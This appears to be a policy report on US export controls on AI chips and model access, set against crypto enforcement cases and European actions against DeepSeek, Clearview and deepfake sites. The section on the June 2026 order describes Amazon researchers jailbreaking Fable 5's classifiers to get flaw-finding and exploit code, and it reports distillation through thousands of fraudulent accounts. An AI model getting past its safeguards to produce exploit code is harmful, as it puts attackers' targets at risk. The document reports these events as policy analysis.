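An operator that rents out 10,000 H100s at $2 an hour each earns about $175 million a year if all of them are always in use. If Chinese companies rent 1,500 of the chips, they account for $26 million of that. If keeping these customers prevents the operator from buying newer chips, it risks losing the other $149 million as its equipment becomes outdated. It should apply for a licence or cut the Chinese companies back to 757 chips.

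A company that built a data centre entirely for one Chinese customer would see this differently. If each chip and its share of the server cost $40,000, the company would recover that money in about two years and four months, not counting electricity and staff. It might well run the chips until they wore out and never buy another. Putting the company on the Entity List would do more damage than refusing it new chips, because a listing can also cut off software and spare parts.

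Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents chips to Chinese customers, is the first prominent test. According to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), it reportedly made $12 billion in deals with Nvidia, and some of the chips may have ended up in China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. According to a government statement quoted in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), the Commerce Department began investigating the company in 2024, and Nvidia put it on a "no sell" list in June 2025. American agents visited the company with Singaporean police that month.

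BIS didn't put Megaspeed on the Entity List until November 23, 2026, after Nvidia's chief executive resigned over his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) reports that BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion and did not claim that any had occurred. This low standard of proof lets officials act quickly when they want to, but in this case they took at least 22 months from the start of the investigation.

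Enforcement also depends on the government of the country where the data centre is located. Stan reports that the United States may respond with import restrictions, new licence rules or Entity List designations if a country tolerates evasion. Singapore's cooperation has already given American agents access to Megaspeed that they never had to Garantex in Moscow.

### Penalties and smuggling cases

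American export penalties are large enough to matter to companies that intend to stay in business. In February 2026 Applied Materials, an American maker of chip factory equipment, agreed to pay about $252 million over shipments worth about $126 million, sent through South Korea to SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer. If half the price was profit, the company gained $63 million, and breaking the rule would have looked profitable only if the company had put the chance of the penalty below 25%.

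Cadence, an American chip-design software company, pleaded guilty in 2025 over sales to a Chinese military university and agreed to pay more than $140 million, about three times the value of the sales. Its case and that of Applied Materials show why a listed American supplier would usually rather refuse an order than hide it, although neither involved AI chips. BTC-e never paid its fine, but Applied Materials had assets and most of its managers within reach of US authorities.

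Smugglers have less to lose, so prosecutors rely more on prison and seizures. The main cases have involved false paperwork, front companies and shipments through third countries.

| Case | What prosecutors described | Status when announced |
|---|---|---|
| Florida, November 2025 | 400 A100s that reached China, and attempts to send newer chips | Four people charged |
| Texas, December 2025 | At least $160 million of H100s and H200s sent or nearly sent abroad | A company and its owner pleaded guilty, and two other people faced charges |
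| New York, March 2026 | $2.5 billion of servers sold to a Southeast Asian company, with at least $510 million of them diverted to China | Three people charged, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro |

The New York charges are allegations, and prosecutors did not charge Super Micro itself. If the allegations are true, a single route carried more than three times as much in a few weeks of 2025 as the Texas defendants handled in several months.

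Nobody knows how much smuggling these cases have stopped. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security in 2025, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If each chip cost $30,000, the Texas case involved about 5,300 chips, less than 4% of the middle estimate. That estimate is very uncertain and the two figures cover different periods, but smugglers could reasonably have thought their chance of getting caught was low.

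Remote access makes some of this smuggling unnecessary, so restricting remote access could bring it back. A Chinese company that can no longer rent 5,000 chips in Malaysia will be willing to pay more for smuggled ones. Rented chips at least stay in a known building, where the owner can switch off the customer's access.

### Checking who rents the chips

In 2023, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed customer checks for cloud computing, adapted from the KYC rules that banks follow. Cloud companies would identify customers who used enough computing to train the most advanced models, keep records and report suspicious cases to the government. The government would help design the checks and update the threshold as technology changed. Egan and Heim argued that this would be more precise than stopping all chip shipments to a country, because a cloud company can cut off one customer and keep serving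 others.

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a broader version, which would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify foreign customers' identities and report those training large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. Companies objected to the cost and to collecting identity documents that foreign competitors wouldn't ask for. In January 2025, President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind the proposal. A year later, the proposal had still not become a final rule.

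In January 2026, BIS reintroduced some of these checks as conditions on selling chips to China. It now considers licences for chips like the H200 case by case instead of presuming that it will refuse them. The buyer must have KYC procedures that prevent unauthorised remote use. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and total shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of its American sales. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that the policy creates "enforcement challenges". This seems likely, since BIS would have to rely largely on Chinese buyers to police their own users.

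The November rule extends customer checks to foreign data centres without regulating them directly. Johnson quotes its requirement for "robust due diligence on their customers", including checks for any direct or indirect ownership from the restricted countries. Wise (2026), in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, had already advised cloud companies to expect more customer verification and more paperwork for each transaction.

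These checks should work better than those at crypto exchanges. An exchange like BitMEX has far too many customers to investigate each one closely. A customer renting 758 H100s at $2 an hour each pays more than $13 million a year, probably has a contract, and talks to the data centre's engineers, so the data centre can afford to investigate it. Checking customers' headquarters and ultimate parents also deals with the trick Binance's American customers used, which was to open accounts through foreign companies.

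A front company with no official Chinese owner is harder to catch. For example, a Singaporean start-up could rent chips in its own name and train a model for a secret Chinese client. The rule covers this, because it applies to computing provided "to or for" a restricted company, but someone has to discover the client. A restricted company could also spread its work over many small accounts. Like Binance's managers, the data centre's managers could notice both tricks if they wanted to.

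### Bargaining over the controls

In June 2026 Reuters reported that an interagency committee had approved adding more than 100 companies, including DeepSeek and the memory-chip maker CXMT, to the Entity List, but the Commerce Department had not published their names. According to Malay Mail's version of the story, *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action*, BIS had not added anyone to the list since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade. Sources said the official in charge of export controls wanted to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing.

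BIS replied that the list was one of many tools it used daily, but suppliers can't refuse to serve a company because of a secret listing. One source told Reuters that publication mattered most for obscure companies, whose business American suppliers might not understand.

*US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Megaspeed listing was the first since that gap began. All seven newly listed companies were in Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand. DeepSeek was not among them. ABC News reported that President Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China, and that Trump said he understood "both sides of it".

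The United States could offer to relax the remote access rule in trade talks with China. Trump met China's leader, Xi Jinping, on the day the rule took effect. Their trade truce runs until January 10, 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Existing data centres have about five weeks after that date to get licences. China has threatened countermeasures if the United States persists, according to *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (Global Times, 2026), and it has leverage because American manufacturers depend on its rare earth minerals. If BIS extends the deadline or freely grants licences after a trade deal, a data centre that kept its Chinese customers will have done better than one that dropped them.

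The United Arab Emirates got easier access by bargaining. American officials had worried that its companies might pass chips or computing power to China, and from 2023 suppliers needed licences to send those companies advanced chips. In May 2025, Trump and the Emirati president announced plans for a huge AI campus in Abu Dhabi, and the Emirates promised large investments in the United States. That November, the Commerce Department authorised the Emirati company G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips, subject to security and reporting conditions. The combined computing power of that many chips is more than 100 times the threshold in the remote access rule.

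A licence with conditions can be better than a ban because it gives G42 something to lose, as a CFTC licence did for Polymarket. But outsiders can't tell how far officials were judging the risk of diversion and how far they were rewarding an investor. Malaysian companies, which face a new licence requirement, may conclude that they need a better trade offer as well as better customer checks.

### Lost business and Chinese chips

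The rule burdens companies not involved in smuggling. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing they sell to Chinese companies from the rest, which could leave some chips idle while others are overloaded. The wording is also open to dispute on what makes data centres "linked". Companies had no chance to comment before the rule took effect, although BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027.

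American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* argues that limits on remote access would probably slow AI development in the United States as well as in hostile countries. This is plausible for cloud companies that would lose foreign revenue, but less so for American AI developers, since chips that Chinese customers can't rent may become cheaper for everyone else.

The more serious objection is that the controls will create a market for Chinese chips. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls "a failure" in May 2025 and said the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in about four years. Huang had an interest in selling more chips, and Chinese companies would have wanted a domestic supplier anyway. But export controls gave Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, customers who had previously preferred Nvidia.

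Regulators also underestimated how well buyers could adapt to previous controls. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes how companies could make up for weaker chips by using more of them, and manufacturers could get around limits on the speed of connections between chips. Rhodium Group's *All In* describes the 2023 controls as a bet that time and innovation favoured the United States even as China tried to replace American technology.

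Huawei's Ascend 910C chip has a TPP of roughly 12,500, about four-fifths of an H100's, so 960 of them match the threshold on paper. They use more electricity, and developers have to adapt software written for Nvidia chips. Supply was also a serious limit in 2025, when the head of BIS told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, most or all of them for companies in China. Huawei has probably increased production since then, but as long as Chinese customers want everything it makes, a data centre in Malaysia will struggle to buy enough.

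BIS has tried to restrict this substitute too, warning companies in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate American export law because Huawei had probably designed or made them with American technology. That warning could deter a Malaysian operator that still wanted Nvidia's next chip, but one that had switched completely to Huawei would have much less reason to worry.

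## Model access: the June 2026 order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, 2026, three days after the San Francisco company Anthropic released the AI models Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company not to let any foreign national use them without a licence. The order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department withdrew the order 18 days later. The order was the first time the United States had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model rather than to the chips that run one.

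### From launch to shutdown

In April, Anthropic had shared an earlier Mythos model with a limited group of companies and institutions because it was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. About 200 firms had access by June, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). Fable 5 and Mythos 5, released on June 9, were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 was for vetted organisations, while Fable 5 was for the public and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen for dangerous requests. When a classifier blocks a request, an older model answers it instead.

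Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a jailbreak, or a way around these safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an administration official said the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

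The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. It required a licence before Anthropic exported or transferred either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", and it threatened criminal and civil penalties. Those terms come from a Bloomberg story that News Times republished as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) says Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic disabled both models that night and left its older ones running. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

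The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic replied that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If that is right, cutting off Fable 5 deprived attackers of very little. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but it named the models it had tested.

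The government has given much less detail. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau (BIS), told Congress in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk and "wasn't based on a phone call". He also said that the State, Defense and Energy departments did not have to approve it, S&P Global (2026) reports.

In March, the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company sought to keep its models out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some observers saw the June order as further punishment because of this. But two weeks after the order, OpenAI also limited the release of a new model, GPT-5.6, at the administration's request. The government was evidently worried about more than one company, though only Anthropic received an export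 order.

### How the order ended

Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5, although it had fewer safeguards. On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply it to named organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that these were over 100 American companies and federal agencies. The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own, according to the letter quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). The government could approve a hundred or so organisations by name, but it could not do the same for Fable 5's public users.

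The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupted harmless programming work more often. In his letter, Lutnick cited a new evaluation of the risk and Anthropic's commitments to look for security problems, report malicious use and work with the government on future releases. The department reserved the right to bring the controls back, according to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026).

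This was effectively a settlement, though much looser than Binance's. Anthropic paid no penalty and got no monitor, and no court approved the terms. The government gained early access to future models and a credible threat against other developers. A June 2 executive order had set up a voluntary system for developers to show the government new models up to 30 days before release, and it expressly avoided creating a licence requirement. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't use that system.

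### Is answering a question an export?

The order took the form of an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a single company privately that it needs a licence for something. BIS doesn't have to publish a proposed rule or invite comments first. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter:

- A regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China and Russia.
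- A provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

The military intelligence rule was a poor fit for the order, which also covered civilians such as a dentist in Canada. The emerging technology provision is broader, but the law requires a consultation process for it. In a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether the department had followed that process and whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard.

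To reach foreigners inside the United States, the letter relied on the concept of a "deemed export". If an Indian engineer on a temporary work visa studies a controlled chip design in Seattle, American law treats the employer as having exported the design to India, even though it never left the country. There would be no export if the engineer had permanent residence (a green card). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *What is a deemed export?* lists universities and high-technology research organisations among the usual applicants for deemed export licences.

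A Fable 5 user sends a question and gets an answer, while the model's parameters stay on the provider's servers, so the user sees nothing comparable to a chip design. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this is probably not a "release" of technology, which the deemed export rule requires. BIS said in 2016 that potential access alone doesn't count as a release. The argument also fits BIS's long-standing view that renting out computing is not an export.

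One reasonable reply from the government is that a rival can use a model's answers to train its own, a technique called distillation, so access may eventually transfer some of what makes the model valuable. Harvard Law Review counters, by analogy, that the deemed export rule excludes the version of a program that computers run, even though programmers can sometimes reconstruct the readable source code from it.

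In the other reply, Rozenshtein suggests that some answers could themselves be controlled technology, for instance if they gave the information needed to develop a cyberweapon. That would justify controls on dangerous answers, but it would justify banning all foreign use only if Anthropic's safeguards couldn't separate those answers from the rest.

No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, an American company whose Canadian staff had lost access, sued on June 23 and dropped the case after access returned (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026). BIS's November rule on rented chips doesn't rely on the June theory, perhaps because the bureau didn't want to test that theory on a whole industry.

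### Why a geofence could not enforce the order

The order combined a location rule with a nationality rule, and an internet address helps only with location.

| User | What an address check would do | What the letter required |
|---|---|---|
| US citizen in Chicago | Admit | No licence |
| Chinese citizen with a green card in California | Admit | No licence |
| Afghan refugee with asylum in Texas | Admit | No licence |
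| German student in Boston | Admit | A licence |
| Canadian lawyer in Toronto | Block | A licence |
| US citizen on holiday in Rome | Block | Apparently a licence, since the letter covered exports to any destination |

Anthropic could have blocked foreign IP addresses and restored access in the United States that weekend, but the German student in Boston would still have been able to use the models. The student would not have needed a VPN or a false statement, because the connection comes from a US address. The same is true of millions of other foreign students, temporary workers and tourists.

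Complying with the nationality part of the order required proof of citizenship or immigration status. Anthropic had introduced an identity check for certain uses in April 2026. It asks for a government identity document and sometimes a selfie, according to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, but it accepts driving licences, which foreign residents can also get. To satisfy the order, Anthropic would have had to ask for a passport, a green card or evidence of asylum, and many Americans have no passport.

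Dual nationality would have mattered less under the June order than when a licence depends on the particular foreign country. The order treated all foreign countries alike, so Anthropic would only have had to establish whether someone counted as a "U.S. person". For cases where the country matters, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports* explains that the agency normally looks at a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, and in doubtful cases at family, job and financial ties.

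Business accounts would have been harder to screen. A company may build Fable 5 into a programming tool that hundreds of its employees use, and Anthropic sees the company's requests but doesn't know who typed them. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised customers to find every internal tool and automated agent that could call the models, then work out which foreign employees and contractors could use them. A request might pass through several companies before reaching Anthropic, and each would have to know the user's status.

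The employer also has to avoid discrimination. It may ask workers whose jobs involve controlled technology for proof of status, but it generally may not limit jobs to citizens or combine this check with the one for permission to work, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024). These rules are familiar to companies that build weapons but not to a marketing agency that uses a chatbot to draft emails.

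In the crypto cases, the strictest checks verified an individual customer's identity and residence, and who controlled a company account. The June order would have gone further, requiring checks on the legal status of each individual customer and of every employee behind each company account. Even Binance's settlement only required the exchange to find out whether a trading firm was American, not to inspect its traders' passports.

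### Costs to privacy and trade

Anthropic said its models served hundreds of millions of people. If an identity check wrongly rejected 2% of 100 million eligible users, two million people would have to appeal or lose access. A crypto exchange can ask for a passport because its customers want to deposit and withdraw money, but someone asked for a passport before getting help with a recipe will probably try another chatbot.

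Identity checks also intrude more on privacy at an AI company than at an exchange, because the passport could be kept alongside conversations about an illness or a divorce rather than a record of trades. Anthropic says that an outside company, Persona, holds the documents and selfies, and that the data is used only to confirm identity, not to train models. Some users were still worried when the checks began, TechRadar reported. During the June episode, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect citizenship and nationality data, according to HSF Kramer. It had also begun keeping Fable 5 users' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. Each of these measures has a sensible purpose, but together they make it much harder to use the strongest models anonymously.

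Foreign businesses learned that they could lose an American model in an evening. William Reinsch, who once ran American export controls, warns in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that very strict controls encourage buyers to switch and other countries to develop alternatives. His earlier examples include night vision equipment and commercial satellites. He doesn't conclude that the United States should sell freely, because some of what it sells will reach China and Russia.

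The June order was too brief to test this argument. A company doesn't rebuild its software around a Chinese model in 18 days, particularly while Anthropic's older models still work, and no published figures show how many customers left. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter within two days asking the government to lift the restrictions, according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald. They had a particular reason to object, since people who defend networks use these models to find flaws before attackers do.

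### Why Anthropic obeyed

Anthropic publicly called the order disproportionate but complied within hours. It could hardly have ignored a threat of criminal penalties from its own government. Its managers and main offices were in the United States, its latest funding round had valued it at $965 billion, and it had just filed confidentially to go public.

Anthropic also blocked far more people than the order required. The letter exposed it to penalties for admitting a foreigner but not for excluding an American, so its safest choice was to exclude everyone. BitMEX and Binance, by contrast, had an incentive to admit users.

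Anthropic's compliance is therefore very weak evidence of how foreign AI services would respond. A Chinese provider with no American offices, bank accounts or investors could have received the same letter and kept operating. BTC-e is a closer comparison for such a provider.

### Country lists and the ownership rule

American AI companies already kept many foreign users out by choice. Anthropic and OpenAI publish lists of the countries they serve, and neither serves China. Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) notes that Anthropic also excludes Russia, North Korea and Iran. These lists restrict access by location, so they don't exclude a Chinese company's office in Singapore.

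In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in a country it doesn't serve, wherever the customer operates. Anthropic said in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) that businesses from restricted countries had kept using its services through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. It argued that such businesses could face legal demands at home to share data or help intelligence services. The Decoder reported that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba could be affected, and TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) put the possible effect on revenue in the hundreds of millions.

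The ownership rule addresses much the same problem as Binance's American customers using foreign shell companies. It is narrower than the June order, which would have required a licence for a Chinese citizen working for a French company to use Claude. The ownership rule allows that use. Anthropic has to investigate one corporate owner instead of thousands of employees, which is feasible for a large contract. For a small account opened with a credit card, it probably has to rely on what the customer declares.

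Anthropic had better reasons than BitMEX to want its block to work. Many of the excluded companies build competing models, and one of Anthropic's stated worries was that they would use Claude to improve those models.

### Distillation and resold access

Restricted companies still gained access. In February 2026, Anthropic said three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed about 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and only 150,000 to DeepSeek, the best known of the three. It said resellers had supplied some of the access. In a memo to Congress the same month, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models.

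Anthropic's figures cover only what it detected and could attribute to a particular developer, so the true total is probably higher. They also come from a company that favours tighter controls on China. The average is fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate customer could match, so volume alone would not show that an account was false.

In September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). During talks in July, Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). They have a point, since developers everywhere distil models, often their own, and the technique is not itself illegal. But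 OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models to build competitors, and a company that opens false accounts presumably knows the developer would refuse it access.

Sources also disagree about how much distillation helped Chinese developers. One American official told Reuters that Washington saw it as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the developers called it one factor among several. Blocking access more tightly would slow these developers much less if they rely mostly on their own research than if they depend on distillation.

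Stricter identity checks would help with false accounts, since 24,000 passports are harder to get than 24,000 email addresses. They would help less with resellers, which may be real companies with real documents. The provider then has to find out who the reseller's customers are, as Binance should have done with its brokers.

Anthropic was giving up revenue to keep these developers out, yet they had millions of exchanges with its models before it announced the problem. It also lacked the leverage BitMEX had over customers with bitcoin on deposit, because when an AI company closes a false account, the customer keeps the answers it has already received.

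## Deployment rules: DeepSeek and other foreign AI services

DeepSeek is the closest AI equivalent to an offshore exchange. It runs a free chatbot from China, has no offices elsewhere, and accepts users from most of the world. Regulators in Italy, South Korea and Germany acted against it in the first half of 2025. DeepSeek mostly agreed to changes that were easy to make, but it refused to stop storing users' data in China.

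### Italy's two regulators

Italians could use DeepSeek's website from November 2023, but regulators paid little attention until its app became popular in January 2025. On January 28, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the company how it handled Italians' data. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and had removed its app from Italian app stores. It also denied that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, applied to it.

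The GDPR covers a company with no European office if it offers services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there. The consumer group Euroconsumers (2025) applied this "targeting" test to DeepSeek, and Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, agreed that DeepSeek met it because people in Italy could still log in to the website. Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) ordered the company to stop processing the data of people in Italy immediately. The breaches it listed include an English-only privacy policy, storage of data in China without the required safeguards, and the lack of a representative in the EU.

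Garante privacy's press release *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025) announced that Italy's data protection authority had blocked DeepSeek. But the order was addressed only to two Chinese companies and gave no instructions to app stores or internet providers. The app had disappeared from app stores before the order, and the website remained accessible afterward.

DeepSeek's chatbot was still accessible on December 10, when officials at AGCM, Italy's competition and consumer authority, asked it how it was. AGCM had been investigating since April whether DeepSeek warned users clearly enough about hallucinations, the false statements that AI models present as fact. In this case DeepSeek behaved much more like an ordinary foreign company. It asked to see the file, attended a hearing and offered commitments through a Milan law firm, whose letter appears in AGCM's *DeepSeek/Informativa su "allucinazioni"*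 (2025).

Italy's competition authority, AGCM, made DeepSeek's commitments binding on December 16, 2025 (AGCM, 2025). DeepSeek had to add warnings in Italian, translate its terms of use and work on reducing hallucinations. It could be fined between €10,000 and €10 million for a breach, and repeated breaches could lead to a suspension of up to 30 days. The warnings were in place by April 2026, according to AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026).

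So one Italian authority was agreeing on the wording of warnings for a service that another had told to stop handling Italians' data. AGCM noted that the Italian terms would be the first time DeepSeek had adapted its site for any country, which is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's claim that it was not in the Italian market.

DeepSeek may have cooperated the second time because it had found good lawyers by then. But the second demand was also easier to meet, since adding a warning under a chat box takes almost no work, while moving Italians' data out of China would have meant rebuilding part of the service.

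### South Korea and Germany

DeepSeek did more to comply in South Korea. After the country's privacy commission began asking questions, the company appointed a local agent and admitted that it had not given enough consideration to Korean law. It suspended new downloads on February 15, 2025, while the website and installed apps kept working. In April the commission found that DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without consent. The data included the text of users' questions, which went to a cloud company owned by ByteDance. DeepSeek stopped sending the questions there and published a privacy policy in Korean, and the app returned to the stores on April 28.

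Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek in May 2025 to meet the EU's conditions for sending data to China or withdraw its app. DeepSeek did neither, and on June 27 Kamp reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. App stores have to review such reports but may disagree with them. Neither company announced that it had removed the app.

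| Case | Legal ground | Who had to act | DeepSeek's response | Service afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, data protection | GDPR | DeepSeek | Denied that the law applied | App withdrawn, website open |
| Italy, consumer protection | Unfair commercial practices | DeepSeek | Accepted binding commitments | Website open, with warnings in Italian |
| South Korea | Data transfers without consent | DeepSeek | Suspended downloads and changed its practices | App back after ten weeks |
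| Germany | GDPR rules on transfers to China | DeepSeek, then Apple and Google | Refused | Website open, no announced removal of the app |

These cases are weaker evidence than they appear that regulators can use app stores to block a foreign AI service. DeepSeek withdrew the app in Italy and South Korea, and in Germany, where it refused, the stores do not appear to have removed it. Removal also leaves the website and installed copies working. None of the regulators told internet providers to block the site, and none published user numbers from before and after it acted.

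### Clearview AI's unpaid fines

Clearview AI, a New York company, defied European regulators more completely. It copied billions of photos of faces from the internet and sells police forces a tool that uses them to identify people. Between 2022 and 2024, five European regulators fined it for using people's faces unlawfully.

| Country | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Italy | €20 million |
| Greece | €20 million |
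| France | €20 million, then €5.2 million for not complying |
| Netherlands | €30.5 million |
| United Kingdom | £7.5 million |

The EU fines against Clearview come to €95.7 million. The company was not known to have paid any of them when the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against it and its managers in October 2025. Clearview had no office in the EU, and its chief lawyer called the Dutch fine "unenforceable".

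According to noyb, Clearview appealed only against the British fine. A tribunal cancelled it in 2023 because Clearview's customers were foreign police forces, but a higher tribunal disagreed in October 2025 and sent the case back. After more than three years, Britain had established that its law covered Clearview but had not collected any of the fine.

Clearview was much more cooperative in the United States, where courts could have seized its property, than in Europe, where regulators could not. In 2022, it settled an Illinois lawsuit by agreeing to stop selling access to its face database to most private companies nationwide. It later gave the members of a class action a 23% stake in the company.

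European authorities could still punish local customers. Sweden fined its own police 2.5 million kronor, about €250,000, in 2021 for using Clearview. The Dutch regulator has said it is considering whether it can hold Clearview's directors personally liable. If European prosecutors charged them, the directors would have to choose, as Binance's founder did, between risking prison and staying out of much of the world.

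### Sexual deepfake sites

The owners of websites that turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes often hide their identities, as BTC-e's did, so authorities have pressured the sites' suppliers, many of which are American. The publication Indicator examined 85 such sites in 2025 and found that 62 relied on Amazon or Cloudflare to host or deliver their pages. It estimated that the sites together earned up to $36 million a year.

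San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 sites in August 2024. By June 2025, ten of the sites were offline or blocked in California, and one company had agreed to pay $100,000. Blocking a site in California achieves less than taking it offline, because it doesn't help someone whose classmate uses a VPN.

MrDeepfakes, a large site for fake celebrity pornography, closed in May 2025 because a "critical service provider" had permanently dropped it. The site did not name the provider, which could have acted because of legal pressure, bad publicity or an unpaid bill. Bitfinex, by contrast, survived losing access to its correspondent bank.

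Payment companies are a less reliable chokepoint because sellers can disguise what they sell. In August 2025, 47 American attorneys general asked payment companies to stop serving deepfake sellers. The Guardian had found in 2024 that payments to ClothOff, a deepfake app, went through a London company that claimed to sell products for architects. Offshore poker sites had used fake golf-ball shops in the same way.

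Pressure from payment companies works better on a company that operates under its real name. Civitai, an American site for sharing image models, banned models of real people in May 2025, partly because of such pressure. It still lost its card processor that month because it allowed other explicit material.

The EU's ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent took effect on December 2, 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The same day, the Commission asked Apple's and Google's app stores, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep nudification apps off their services. The Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* describes app stores as often the main way users reach these apps. If so, removing a nudification app from the stores would hurt its business more than removal hurt DeepSeek, whose users could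 go to its website. It is too early to know how many apps will be removed.

Authorities also have an easier case against these sites than against DeepSeek. A host loses little by dropping a nudification site, and hardly anyone will defend the site in public. Many millions of people use DeepSeek's chatbot for ordinary purposes, so Apple or Amazon would want a clearer legal reason to act against it.

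### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU AI Act applies to foreign companies that put AI systems or models on the EU market, and to some whose systems produce output used there. Most of its rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring, will not apply until December 2027 or later. But the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models against their providers since August 2, 2026.

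The AI Office now has four main powers, which Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, sets out:

- It can demand documents and information.
- It can test a model and require access to it.
- It can order a provider to reduce risks, restrict a model in the EU, or withdraw or recall it.
- It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for misleading answers or refused access.

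For a provider with less than €500 million in turnover, the maximum fine is €15 million. A company like DeepSeek, which offers its chatbot for free, could therefore face a fine that is large compared with its European revenue. But the Commission would have as much trouble collecting it as Italy has had collecting from Clearview.

A foreign provider of general-purpose models must also appoint an authorised representative in the EU, unless its models are open-source and pose no "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. The representative keeps documents and answers the AI Office's questions. It must resign and inform the office if the provider breaks the rules, but the Act doesn't make it pay the provider's fines. By contrast, the DSA lets authorities hold a foreign platform's representative liable for breaches.

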